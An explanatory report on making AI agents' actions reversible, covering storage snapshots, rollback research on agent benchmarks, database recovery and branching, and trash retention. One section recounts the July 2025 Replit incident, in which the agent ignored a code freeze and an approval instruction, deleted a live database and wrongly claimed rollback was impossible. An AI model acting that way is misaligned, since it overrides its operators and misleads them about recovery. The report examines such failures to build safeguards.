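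Replit, whose agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, hosts its users' projects on copy-on-write storage. In *Inside Replit’s Snapshot Engine*, Brewster and Chávez present instant copies of the file system as one of the tools that make an agent's work reversible. Replit versions its databases separately. An earlier Replit post describes the simplification behind the storage design. Each project runs in only one place at a time, so the company could leave the file system on the machine that runs the project and move only the disk to another machine, without coordinating several writers.

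TigerData, a storage vendor, describes Replit's storage as three tiers. The project's machine uses the copy-on-write file system btrfs. It reads and writes disk blocks over the network through servers that Replit calls "margarine". These servers keep the data in Google's cloud storage as 16 MB objects that never change. Two versions of a disk can therefore share every object that is the same in both, and an old version stays readable as long as its objects exist. Some reads are wasteful, because a margarine server must fetch a whole 16 MB object when a program needs a 4 KB block that isn't in the server's cache.

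Cortex adopted a similar design after giving up on its 144 GiB copies. Cortex's *Snapshots, copy-on-write, and the economics of agent sandboxes* describes a small server that divides the disk into chunks and fetches only those the sandbox reads. The disk still behaves like an ordinary one for Firecracker and the programs in the sandbox.

Developers who don't want to commit to one method can use *StateFork* (2026), from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. It provides the same save and restore commands for Docker, CRIU, Firecracker and several other systems, and measures the time and storage each one uses. What a restore recovers still depends on the underlying system.

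### What a complete machine snapshot leaves out

Even a snapshot of all of a machine's disk and memory cannot restore anything outside that machine. DeltaBox passes network traffic through a separate program that keeps connections open during a rollback, but it cannot undo the traffic's effects on other machines. Dong and colleagues consider it safe to repeat a language model request or a package download. A write to a remote database needs a transaction or a compensating action on the service's side.

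Open network connections often break. E2B drops them all when it takes a snapshot, including the one that carries a command's output to the harness, and Firecracker does not guarantee that they survive. CRIU can sometimes save a connection. TCP, the protocol beneath most internet traffic, numbers the data so that both ends can track what has arrived. CRIU's *TCP connection* describes a Linux repair mode that lets CRIU set these numbers on a new connection without sending anything to the other end. The restored program needs the same network address as before. A firewall rule must also block incoming data until the connection is restored, because Linux would otherwise reply that the connection no longer exists.

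This works for a program that stays frozen between saving and restoring, for example while an administrator moves it to another computer. But it is of little use for undoing an agent's work. If the program kept running after the checkpoint, the two ends of the connection have exchanged more data, and the saved numbers no longer match those at the other end.

Restoring a machine can also duplicate values that should be unique. A program's memory may include the starting value from which it generates random numbers. If the original machine keeps running after the snapshot and a second machine is later started from that snapshot, both may produce the same "random" order number or secret key. Firecracker's documentation says that resuming more than once from the same state is insecure without a safeguard against this. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) examines possible safeguards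 for cloud services that start many copies of one machine. AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells developers to create identifiers and secrets only after a machine has started from its snapshot.

The clock in a restored Firecracker machine continues from the moment of the snapshot until some program corrects it. If the shop's owner saved a test version of the shop on 30 December and resumed it on 2 January, it could go on accepting codes that had expired at the end of the year. A wrong clock can also break connections to other services, because many of them reject requests with an old time stamp. In the forum thread *VMs booting with outdated system time after suspension*, a customer of the hosting company Fly.io reported that cryptographic signatures failed on every request a resumed machine handled before its clock was correct. The customer went back to stopping machines completely instead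 of suspending them.

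## Do agents perform better when they can go back and try again?

People often roll back an agent's work after noticing a mistake, but an agent can also return to a saved state partway through a task and try something different. In several experiments, agents that could do this completed more tasks. The gains depended on which state they returned to and what they remembered, and some versions did worse than agents that could not go back.

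### Three uses of saved states

Dong and colleagues, who built DeltaBox, describe three kinds of work that require restoring a machine many times.

Tree search lets an agent branch from saved states. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program picks the most promising saved state, has the model try an action from it and scores the result. It then updates the scores of the earlier states on that path and picks again, which may mean returning to a state many steps back. A system called SWE-Search fixes more software bugs this way than an agent that makes a single attempt without going back.

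Another use is to run several attempts in parallel from copies of the same starting state and keep the best one, such as the one that passes the most tests. This is called best-of-N sampling.

Reinforcement learning also needs many copies, but uses them to train the model. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, runs a group of attempts from the same state at every training step. If the starting states differed, an attempt could score well just because it had an easier start. A variant called Tree-GRPO starts new attempts partway through existing ones, so the shared beginning runs only once.

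### Who decides to go back

In *AgentRewind*, the agent itself decides when to go back, using two extra tools. One lists up to 80 earlier points in the run with a summary of what happened after each, and the other returns to the point the agent chooses. To use the second tool, the agent must write a note for the next attempt.

*Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for browsing websites, later named WebRollback. After every action, the system uses a separate prompt to have the model judge the new page and decide whether to continue or go back. If the model decides to go back, the system prompts it again to choose which step to return to.

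GA-Rollback uses a second model, the "assistant", to check each action of the first. *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two safeguards against needless rollbacks. The system ignores the assistant's feedback if the average probability of its words falls below 0.93. In household tasks, the assistant also waits until the agent has taken six actions, because opening cupboards to see what is inside can look like a series of mistakes. *BacktrackAgent* (2025) similarly uses separate components to detect errors in an agent that operates apps through their screens.

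*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), a system in which the agent can ask to go back but a reviewer model decides whether it does. The reviewer also inspects the work every four to eight steps. After each inspection, it rates the urgency *u* from 0 to 1, and the next inspection comes 4 + 4(1 − *u*) steps later, so an urgency of 0.8 gives a wait of 4.8 steps.

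The schedule helps when an agent doesn't notice that it is stuck. In one run, an agent tried several programs to read an old Excel file, but none were installed. It then repeated an earlier command and got the same output. It never asked to go back, but the reviewer sent it back, and on the next attempt it extracted the text directly from the file and answered correctly. Yu and colleagues concede that the agent might also have succeeded by changing its approach without a rollback, since the failed commands had damaged nothing.

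### How far back, and with what memory

Going back too far throws away good work, while not going back far enough leaves the cause of the failure in place. RIR therefore looks for the latest checkpoint at which the obstacle is gone. The model first narrows the run to a range of steps that probably contains the mistake. It then compares short descriptions of the saved states in that range. If the range runs from step *l* to step *u*, the ideal restore point is

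*r* = max { *i* between *l* and *u* : restoring checkpoint *i* removes the obstacle }.

The model can only estimate whether a checkpoint meets this condition, because it may have misunderstood the obstacle.

Restoring the agent's context also removes its memory of the failed attempt, so without notes it may repeat the mistake. But going back can make some notes false. If the shop's agent deletes the campaign folder and then returns to a state from before the deletion, the note "the folder is gone" is no longer true, though "the 40 codes are valid until the end of the year" still is. RIR's notes contain the goal, facts about how the environment behaves, milestones from earlier attempts and the reasons for the latest failure. They deliberately leave out the agent's current situation, which the restored context already describes.

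### AgentRewind on long engineering tasks

*AgentRewind* appeared in August 2026 together with MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five benchmarks. In one task, the agent has to recover colleagues' lost commits and remove leaked passwords from a Git repository's history. If it cleans the history first, it permanently deletes the lost commits.

Each task has 5 to 12 automatic checks, which the agent cannot see. When it submits its work, it learns only about the first check that failed. The run ends when every check passes or when five submissions in a row fail at the same check. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

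| Strategy | After a failed check | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The agent keeps working from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with notes | Everything resets, and notes on past failures carry over | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety review | As Continue, but a small second model can block any action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | The agent may return to an earlier checkpoint with its notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |

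With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind scores 25.6 points higher than Continue, and restarting with notes scores 15.8 points higher. The 9.8-point gap between AgentRewind and restarting may not come entirely from choosing a better restore point, because the two strategies also use different notes. A program compiles the restart notes from the failed checks, while AgentRewind's agent writes its own. With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind's lead over restarting was statistically significant for progress through the checks but not for tasks solved.

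The advantage was modest on short tasks and much larger on medium and long ones. It also held with two other harnesses: the success rate rose from 58.5% to 81.7% with one and from 67.1% to 82.9% with the other.

MettleBench suits rollback in two ways. Its designers, who also built AgentRewind, included a task only if doing the work in the wrong order made a check fail, although every task can be solved without going back. The agent also learns from the automatic checks that something is wrong, while an agent working for the shop's owner might not find out until a customer complains. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. AgentRewind solved 83.1% of them, four tasks more than Continue, which solved 78.7%. Restarting solved 70.8%.

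The researchers also switched off one part of AgentRewind at a time, using GPT-5.4 on MettleBench:

- Without restoring the files, it solved 43.9% of tasks.
- Without the notes, it solved 51.2%.
- Without restoring the conversation, it solved 65.9%.

The first two results are lower than the 62.2% for an agent that never goes back, so a partial rollback can be worse than no rollback. If only the conversation returns to an earlier point, the agent works from an outdated description of the files. The notes may have mattered so much partly because the researchers set the model to choose its most likely output every time. Given the same context, such a model will probably make the same choice.

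### One mistake and three ways of handling it

A task from the same study, run with GPT-5.4 mini, shows the effect of the restore point. The agent had to repair the code in the Python library Astropy that reads FITS files, a format for astronomical images, and then catalogue a set of images. Six of the files were deliberately broken, and the agent had to leave them unchanged so that the repaired library could be tested on them.

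1. The agent repaired the library correctly.
2. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting. With this setting, the program "fixed" unreadable files by overwriting them, so the six broken files became valid images.
3. The agent got through only 8 of the 10 checks.
4. It returned to the checkpoint just before it had run the catalogue program. An earlier checkpoint would have cost it the library repairs, and a later one would have kept the overwritten files.
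5. Its note described the damage the wrong setting had done. On the second attempt it used the right setting and passed all ten checks.

Under the Continue strategy, the agent made the same mistake and tried to recreate the broken files. The library correctly rejected the new files, but their contents differed from the originals, and the run ended at 9 out of 10. Each restart restored the original files but discarded the library repairs. After 26 restarts, the run ended at 8 out of 10. In some attempts the agent damaged the files again, and in others it left out part of the paperwork.

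A more systematic test started from 50 failed Continue runs. The researchers copied each failed state and gave two agents the same account of what had gone wrong. The agent that could only continue rescued 4 of the 50 runs, and the one that could go back rescued 15.

### RIR: restoring and remembering measured apart

Yu and colleagues tested RIR with three models on three benchmarks. ALFWorld contains household tasks in a simulated home, and ScienceWorld contains simulated science experiments, both described in text. GAIA contains questions that require web searches, code and files. The limit per task was 50 steps in ALFWorld, 100 in ScienceWorld and 24 in GAIA.

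The table compares RIR with five other methods by average success across the three benchmarks. ReAct is a plain agent with no special means of recovery. Self-Refine adds a critic's comments to the context but restores nothing. Reflexion restarts a failed task once, with notes. LATS is a tree search, and GA-Rollback is Li and colleagues' method.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
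| ReAct | 39.2% | 62.9% | 71.9% |
| Self-Refine | 34.2% | 55.7% | 71.5% |
| Reflexion | 43.9% | 58.1% | 73.5% |
| LATS | 37.6% | 53.3% | 67.3% |
| GA-Rollback | 41.0% | 47.7% | 70.0% |
| RIR | 47.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |

RIR had the best average with every model. With DeepSeek-V3, all the other recovery methods did worse than the plain agent. Tree search may have done poorly because the number of steps was fixed, so each step spent on another branch left one fewer for finishing the task.

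On ScienceWorld, Yu and colleagues separated the effect of going back from the effect of the notes. In the "rollback only" version, the reviewer still keeps notes, but the acting agent doesn't see them.

| Version | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent (ReAct) | 31.4% | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Notes only | 34.0% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Rollback only | 35.4% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
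| Both | 36.7% | 76.8% | 79.7% |

Each part helped a little, and together they helped more. The differences for Qwen3-14B are small, and the tables do not give the variation between runs.

The choice of restore point mattered most with Qwen3.8-27B. Always returning to the start gave 71.6%, and picking a checkpoint in one pass gave 72.0%. Both are below the 75.6% for an agent that had notes and never went back. Rollback improved on that result only with the two-stage search.

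The timing of reviews also affected the success rate. With DeepSeek-V3, the rate was 73.4% when only the agent's requests triggered reviews and 76.8% when RIR combined requests with its flexible schedule. Combining requests with a fixed schedule led to more reviews and rollbacks, but a success rate of only 69.0%.

### When the second attempt repeats the first

In one failure Yu and colleagues describe, an agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It could hold only one object at a time, and its second action was to pick up a hand towel. After that, whenever it tried to pick up anything else, including the cloth it needed, the environment returned "Nothing happens."

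The reviewer blamed the sink and the objects and overlooked that the agent's hand was full. The first two rollbacks returned to a point after the agent had taken the towel, so it was still holding it. The second rollback kept the towel on purpose, as useful progress. According to the notes, the agent could not interact with the cloth.

The fourth rollback finally returned the agent to the start, when its hand was empty. The agent picked up the towel again. Its notes still listed the cloth as unusable, so going back to the correct restore point didn't help. It ran out of steps after nine rollbacks, six of them to the same checkpoint. The model that chose the restore points had a count of how often each one had already failed. It was supposed to prefer points with low counts, but it sometimes treated a high count as an advantage.

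Anyone reviewing an agent's second attempt should therefore check both its notes and the restored files. Deleting a wrong note may help more than another rollback.

### More attempts for the same cost

Going back costs extra model calls, so a fair comparison would let the other agents spend as much. *AgentRewind* sets no limit on time, steps or tokens (the units of text by which providers charge), and reports neither tokens nor money. A rough calculation shows why this matters. If GPT-5.4 solves 62.2% of tasks in one Continue run, two separate runs would together solve at most

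1 − (1 − 0.622)² ≈ 86%.

This is close to AgentRewind's 87.8%. The true figure would be lower, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. But three runs could in principle reach 95%, so whether rollback beats fresh attempts depends on how many attempts the same money would buy.

Yu and colleagues give more detail on how much computation each method used. If each step counts as one model call, RIR with DeepSeek-V3 needed about 52 calls per ScienceWorld task, including those for reviews and for choosing restore points. The version with only notes needed about 45, and the version with only rollback needed about 59. RIR therefore performed better than rollback alone with fewer calls, and it scored six points higher than notes alone with about 17% more calls. With Qwen3.8-27B, always restarting took about 62 calls, against 50 for RIR, and solved fewer tasks. These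 counts don't account for the length of each call.

RIR lost only on GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where it scored 50.7% and Reflexion scored 52.6%. In that test, the 24-step limit applied separately to each of Reflexion's two attempts, so Reflexion could use up to twice as many steps.

Li and colleagues' results also show no consistent advantage for rollback over simple retries. Averaged over arithmetic puzzles, household tasks and a simulated online shop, GA-Rollback beat Reflexion with one of three models and lost narrowly with the other two. Combining the methods gave the best average with all three models, but the combination also allowed more chances to correct mistakes than either method alone. With Qwen2.5-14B, for example, GA-Rollback averaged 48.8%, Reflexion 50.1% and the combination 53.8%.

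There is stronger evidence that rollback beats continuing to repair a damaged state than that it beats starting again. Its advantage over starting again is clearest on long tasks, where much of the early work is sound and would take a lot of work to redo.

### From test environments to live services

ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and GA-Rollback let an agent go back by resetting the simulation and replaying its earlier actions. The simulation responds the same way each time, but a live shop's prices and stock may have changed, and replaying an order could place it twice. AgentRewind reads the earlier results from its log instead of replaying the actions.

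WebRollback is the only one of the four methods whose main tests took place on live websites. It records the web address at each step and goes back by loading an earlier one. With a limit of 16 steps, it improved success as follows on two sets of tasks:

| Model | Tasks | No rollback | WebRollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | WebVoyager | 38.1% | 44.3% |
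| Qwen2.5-72B | Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | WebVoyager | 49.6% | 51.9% |

The gains range from about two to six points, and two of the four are no larger than the variation between runs. On a sample of 100 tasks, the methods performed about equally with a limit of 8 steps, and rollback gained an advantage as the limit rose.

Loading an earlier address brings back a page but does not reverse what the agent did on the site, such as submitting a form. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many real actions are harder to reverse, or impossible. Their tests provide little evidence about such actions, because typical tasks involve finding information, comparing prices or checking availability. The researchers also left out 55 sites, mostly because of connection problems and measures against automated visitors. These included Amazon, Booking.com and several airlines, where a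 wrong click can cost money.

The shop's owner would use these methods most safely by letting the agent practise on a copy of the shop's files and database. The agent could go back and try again there as often as it needed, and the owner could hold the deployment and the emails until the result had passed its checks.

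## How can a database be returned to the moment before a mistake?

Practising on a copy keeps an agent's failed attempts out of the shop's data, but mistakes can still reach the live database. If a hosting company runs that database, recovery depends on the database's records of its earlier states.

### Why a committed transaction cannot be cancelled

The changes in a transaction take effect together or not at all. Other users' transactions cannot see the intermediate steps, according to *Transactions* in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. The command `BEGIN` opens a transaction. Aalto University's course text *Transactions and multi step operations* explains that a transaction ends with either `COMMIT`, which makes all its changes permanent, or `ROLLBACK`, which discards them.

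An agent can use a transaction as a safety check. It opens one with `BEGIN`, deletes the old codes and reads how many rows the database reports as deleted. If it expected five and the number is 45, it can restore them all with `ROLLBACK`. But if the agent sends a `DELETE` without `BEGIN`, PostgreSQL wraps that statement in its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds.

After the commit, `ROLLBACK` can no longer undo the deletion. Other transactions may already have read the new data and acted on it. For example, the checkout may have rejected a customer's code and recorded an order at full price. Removing the deletion from the database's history would leave that order unexplained. Databases therefore treat a commit as final, and any repair has to be a new transaction that gets the old values from somewhere else.

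If one transaction stayed open for the agent's whole task, the shop could not use any of the agent's changes until the end, and the database would have to keep old versions of rows all that time, as Ang, Durand and colleagues point out in *BranchBench* (2026). PostgreSQL allows savepoints, which are marks inside a transaction that the agent can return to. But returning to one discards every change made after it, so the agent cannot keep two alternatives and compare them.

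### Replaying the log up to a chosen moment

Point-in-time recovery rebuilds a database as it stood at a chosen moment. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes the three parts this method needs.

Recovery starts with a base backup, a copy of all the database's files. The database can keep running during the backup, so some of the copied files may be newer than others, but later recovery steps correct this mismatch.

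The second part is the write-ahead log. Pigsty's *How PITR Works* explains that PostgreSQL writes each change to this log before applying it to the data files. Its main purpose is to repair the database after a crash. PostgreSQL divides the log into 16 MB files and normally reuses old ones. For point-in-time recovery, an administrator sets PostgreSQL to copy each full file to an archive before reusing it.

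The last part is replay, in which the server starts from the base backup and applies the logged changes in order until it reaches the chosen moment. If the base backup finished at 3:00 and the agent deleted the codes at 14:07, the server replays about 11 hours of changes and stops just before the deletion. The administrator can give the stopping point as a time or as a named restore point. Creating one just before an agent starts work means nobody has to search for the right second later.

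Several details can get in the way:

- The stopping point must be later than the end of the base backup. To reach an earlier moment, the administrator needs an older backup.
- PostgreSQL archives only full log files. On a quiet server, recent changes may not reach the archive for a long time unless the administrator sets a limit, such as one minute. ClickHouse's *Backup and restore* describes a hosted PostgreSQL service that archives the log every 60 seconds or 16 MB, whichever comes first.
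- Recovery applies to every database on the server, so it cannot bring back a single table.
- The log does not cover the server's configuration files.
- An ordinary export made with the tool `pg_dump` cannot serve as the base backup.

The administrator may not know exactly when the mistake happened and may need several tries. PostgreSQL allows for this by starting a new "timeline" after each recovery. It numbers the new log files differently, so they don't overwrite the original history. Someone who recovers to 14:00 and finds that this was too early can still recover to 14:06.

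### Getting the codes back without losing 90 orders

Suppose the agent deletes the 40 valid codes at 14:07, and a customer's complaint alerts the owner at 14:52. The shop receives two orders a minute, so 90 good orders have arrived in those 45 minutes.

If the owner restores the live database to just before 14:07, the codes come back and the 90 orders disappear. The customers have still paid, so the payment company has records of 90 purchases that are missing from the shop's database. The shop also cannot take orders during the restore.

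Restoring to a separate copy avoids this:

1. The owner blocks the agent's access to the database and leaves the shop open.
2. An administrator restores the base backup on a second server and replays the log to 14:06:59.
3. The administrator checks that the copy contains the 40 codes. If it doesn't, the deletion happened earlier than anyone thought, and the replay has to stop sooner.
4. A query lists the codes that are in the copy but not in the live database.
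5. The owner removes from the list any code that somebody deleted on purpose.
6. The administrator inserts the remaining rows into the live database in one transaction, checks that there are 40, and commits.

The live database now has both the codes and the 90 orders. The merge is simple here because nobody else was changing the codes. In other cases the two versions can conflict:

- An employee may have noticed at 14:30 that the code SPRING10 was missing and created it again with a different expiry date. PostgreSQL's `ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING` option would keep the employee's version, but somebody still has to decide which date is right.
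- Deleting a code may also have deleted the records of who had used it. Those records have to come back too, after the codes they refer to.
- Inserting rows can set off automatic actions, such as an email announcing a new code.
- If the agent changed a value instead of deleting it, neither version may be correct. Say it changed the stock of a mug from 200 to 500 at 14:07, and customers have since bought six. The copy has 200 and the live database has 494, but the right number is 194.

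Some hosting companies use the safer method by default and restore to a new database. Sliplane's *Backups* describes a restore that leaves the existing database unchanged. Render's *Point in time recovery* describes one that lets customers check the new database before connecting their application to it.

Replit replaces the live data instead. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, a user who has restored the database to one moment can then restore it to an earlier moment but not a later one. A shop owner using Replit would have to pause the shop, export the 90 orders, restore the database and add the orders again.

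### Branches: quick copies that an agent can change

A database branch is a writable copy of a database, made by copy-on-write. Neon, a hosted PostgreSQL service, builds its branches from the write-ahead log. Its storage servers keep the log and use it to reconstruct pages, the small blocks in which a database stores its rows. To create a branch, Neon marks a position in the log. The original and the branch share everything before that position, and each then continues with its own log. The first read of a page may be slower, because Neon may have to replay a chain of log entries to reconstruct it.

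The mark can be at an earlier position, so a branch can also replace the second server in the shop's recovery. The administrator would create a branch at 14:06:59 and copy the missing codes from it.

Branches can also help find the moment of a mistake. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that has to find which of 1,000 transactions made the order records inconsistent. It creates a branch from a known good state, replays the first 500 transactions and checks the result. If the error is there, it tries the first 250 on a new branch, and so on. About ten branches are enough, because each test halves the range.

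The most common use of branches is to test a migration, a change to the database's structure such as adding a column. In another example from Ang and colleagues, an agent adds loyalty levels to a customer table. It creates branch B1 and adds the column there, then creates B2 from B1 and fills in the levels using a set of thresholds. Tests on B2 show nearly all customers in the lowest level because the thresholds are wrong. The agent returns to B1, creates B3 from it and tries new thresholds. The tests pass on B3, so the agent merges it into the main database and deletes the other branches.

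Of the commercial systems that Ang and colleagues compared, only Dolt has full built-in support for comparing and merging branches. Dolt stores data in a tree of hashed pieces, much as Git does with files. On the others, the agent or a developer usually runs the tested migration again on the main database. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) describes a small database for agents that run in a web browser. The database can merge changes to data and structure, and move a branch's starting point forward so the agent can use newer data without starting over.

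A developer can also create database branches with a copy-on-write file system. FN2's *A Disposable Postgres for Ephemeral Dev Environments in 300 ms* describes such a system at a firm where 20 to 50 agents may be writing software at once. The agents' test versions used to share one database, so the firm refused to run any that included a migration, which would have broken everyone else's tests. Now each test version gets its own database, and the agent's migration runs there.

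Every night, a program copies the test database, shuts the copy down cleanly and takes a ZFS snapshot. The clean shutdown saves time, because a database copied while running has to replay its log before it can accept connections. In one developer's measurements with a database of only about 300 MB, one new database was ready in 283 milliseconds, and nine together took up 454 MB of disk space. Building the nightly copy took 27 seconds and would take longer with a larger database.

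### Restoring code and data together

Suppose the agent renames the database column `expiry` to `valid_until` and updates the checkout code to match. If the owner then restores only the code, the checkout will look for `expiry`, which no longer exists. Restoring only the database also breaks the checkout, because the new code looks for `valid_until`. For the same reason, a database change can prevent a firm from going back to an earlier deployment.

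Landgraf and Soto (2025), in *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots*, show how a platform can match each version of an agent's work with a snapshot of the database. After every change by the agent, the platform takes a snapshot and stores its identifier with the details of that version. To go back, it looks up the identifier, restores the snapshot and waits for Neon to finish. The platform keeps the list of versions in a separate database, because going back would otherwise erase the entries for later versions.

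Restoring the database along with the code works well while an agent is still building an application. In a live shop, restoring the database to match last week's code would delete a week of orders. A finished application therefore needs one database for development, which can be rolled back with the code, and another for customers' data.

In May 2025, two months before the Lemkin incident, Replit (2025) announced previews of checkpoints and a "time travel" feature. Neon explained that when a user chose a checkpoint, Replit requested a branch of the database as it was at the exact time of the checkpoint. Replit then loaded the matching code and the agent's memory, and ran this older version separately from the current one. If the user decided to go back permanently, the branch replaced the current database.

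### The Replit incident of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's agent. According to Fortune, he had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system was to change. The agent still ran commands that wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run unauthorised commands, had "panicked" when queries returned nothing and had ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. The agent wrote this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, and the record of the commands is better evidence.

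Lemkin recovered the data although the agent had said a rollback would not work. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, while Replit's spokesman credited the company's checkpoints. Both could be true if Lemkin started the rollback himself. The spokesman told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" the limitation, and that Replit had since made it search the company's documentation before answering. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge an agent if it made such a claim in future.

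Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from production, the live system, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. By 24 July the separation was in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

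Replit's rules are now much stricter. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database reach production only when the user publishes. Before that, Replit marks changes that could delete data, offers a test on a temporary copy of production and asks for approval.

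The user can still approve a harmful change. For example, if a migration renames a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the column's data is lost. Replit also warns that an application may be using an outside database instead of the one Replit manages, so the owner should check which one it uses before relying on these protections.

Replit has also changed what a rollback includes. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects "Database" under additional options, and even then it restores only the development database. *Data recovery* is newer, since it covers a backup feature from September 2026, and it describes a rollback as always restoring the files, the development database and the agent's memory together. Users can check what will change in the confirmation message.

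Neither version restores the production database. To return a live application and its data to the same moment, the user has to restore the production database, roll back the code to the matching checkpoint and publish again.

### How well databases cope with agents

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents on Neon created 20 times as many branches and performed 50 times as many rollbacks as humans did.

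Ang and colleagues tested how well current systems handle such work. In each of five workloads, a program had two hours to repeatedly create a branch, change some data and check the result. Neon and Dolt could run the widest range of tasks, but neither completed all five workloads.

| Workload | Steps | Completed by Neon | Completed by Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | All |
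| Finding a faulty transaction | 10 | All | All |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | All |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown, did not finish |

Neon gives every active branch its own computing resources, so queries stay fast, but its hosted service allowed only 20 active branches at a time. This limit explains most of its low results. Dolt runs all branches on one server. It created branches about 25 times faster than Neon and switched between them about 1,500 times faster. But as branches and changes accumulated, reads from Dolt became up to 4,000 times slower than reads from Neon. The comparison is uneven because Neon ran as an online service, with network delays, while the researchers ran Dolt on their own server.

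Copy-on-write branches can also take up more space than expected. In the software development workload, Neon used 4.0 GB of extra storage and Dolt 93 MB, even though Neon completed fewer steps. Ang and colleagues attribute this to migrations that filled in new data across whole tables. They consider Neon's storage figures only a rough guide.

*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) attributes the poor results to differences in how branches are used. Developers create a few long-lived branches, while tree search may need hundreds or thousands of states. The shop's owner needs one branch to recover the codes and perhaps a few more to test migrations, and current systems can handle that many.

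### Late discovery and copied personal data

Point-in-time recovery works only while the service keeps the necessary backups and log. Sliplane, Render and ClickHouse's PostgreSQL service keep them for seven days. Appwrite lets customers choose a period of one to 35 days. Replit's default is seven days. Users on any plan can shorten this to as little as six hours or turn recovery off, and those on the more expensive plans can extend it to 28 days.

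If the agent deletes the codes on 1 December and the owner notices on 9 December, a seven-day window no longer includes any state with the codes. Replit's release note *September 4, 2026* (2026) announced a cheaper way to keep older states, by making one complete backup of the production database each day. Users can keep these backups for up to 28 days, depending on their plan. The backup from the night before the deletion would still contain the codes, except any the shop added after that backup.

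Replit restores the whole database, not selected rows. If a database receives two orders a minute around the clock, restoring it to a point eight days earlier would remove about 23,000 orders, and the owner would have to export them all and add them back. A long retention period doesn't help if an agent with access to the database has also deleted the backups.

A branch of a live database contains customers' names, addresses and orders, and an agent that can query the branch can read them. With FN2's nightly export, the developer can conveniently remove sensitive data before any agent gets a copy. A direct copy-on-write branch has no export step, so somebody has to remove or disguise the data in the branch before giving an agent access. The log archive needs protection too, because it contains practically everything in the database, according to PostgreSQL's manual.

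Deleting a customer's record from the live database does not remove it from existing branches and backups. If the shop erases a customer's data at the customer's request and later restores a state from before the deletion, the data comes back. The shop therefore needs a separate list of deletion requests so it can repeat the deletions after a restore.

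## What do trash folders and version histories save, and for how long?

The web shop stores its invoices, product photos and customer emails on services such as Google Drive and Gmail, not in its database. These services keep most deleted items recoverable for a few weeks, and many also keep earlier versions of each file. Both features suit a person who deletes a few files by hand and soon notices a mistake, but an agent can delete thousands of items in minutes, sometimes bypassing the trash.

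### How soft deletion works

Soft deletion means marking an item as deleted and keeping it for a set time before erasing it. The marker is easiest to see in Amazon S3, which stores files as "objects" in containers called buckets. Suppose the shop keeps its product photos in a bucket with versioning turned on. AWS's *Working with delete markers* describes what happens when an agent deletes one:

1. The agent sends an ordinary delete request for `mug.jpg`.
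2. S3 leaves the photo in place and adds a delete marker, a placeholder with the same name and no data, as the newest version.
3. Anyone who asks for `mug.jpg` now gets a "404 Not Found" error, and ordinary listings of the bucket leave the photo out.

To undelete the photo, a developer deletes the marker, as AWS's *Managing delete markers* explains. The photo then becomes the current version again.

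This protection doesn't cover every deletion. A delete request that includes a version's identifier permanently erases that version, according to AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*. A person using the web console has to type "permanently delete" first, but a program only has to send the request. If nobody has turned versioning on, even an ordinary delete request is permanent, according to AWS's *DeleteObject*. If versioning is suspended, S3 gives new files no version identifier of their own, and an ordinary delete request erases them.

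S3 keeps old versions indefinitely unless the customer adds a lifecycle rule, which can erase them after a chosen number of days. Google and Microsoft set the time limit themselves. A deleted file stays in the user's Drive trash for 30 days, and an administrator can restore it for 25 days after that, according to Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*.

### The rules at each service

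The other rules in the table come from Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, Microsoft's *Restore deleted items from the site collection recycle bin* and GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*. SharePoint is Microsoft's service for a team's files. The OneDrive rules are for work and school accounts.

| Service | How long | Who can restore | What does not come back | Can a user or program skip the trash? |
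|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | 30 days in the trash, then 25 more | The user, then only an administrator | Sharing with other people; My Maps files; files that exceed the storage limit | Yes, by emptying the trash or through the API |
| Gmail | 30 days in the trash, then 25 more | The user, then only an administrator | After the first 30 days: drafts, spam and labels | Yes, by emptying the trash; a program needs full mail permission |
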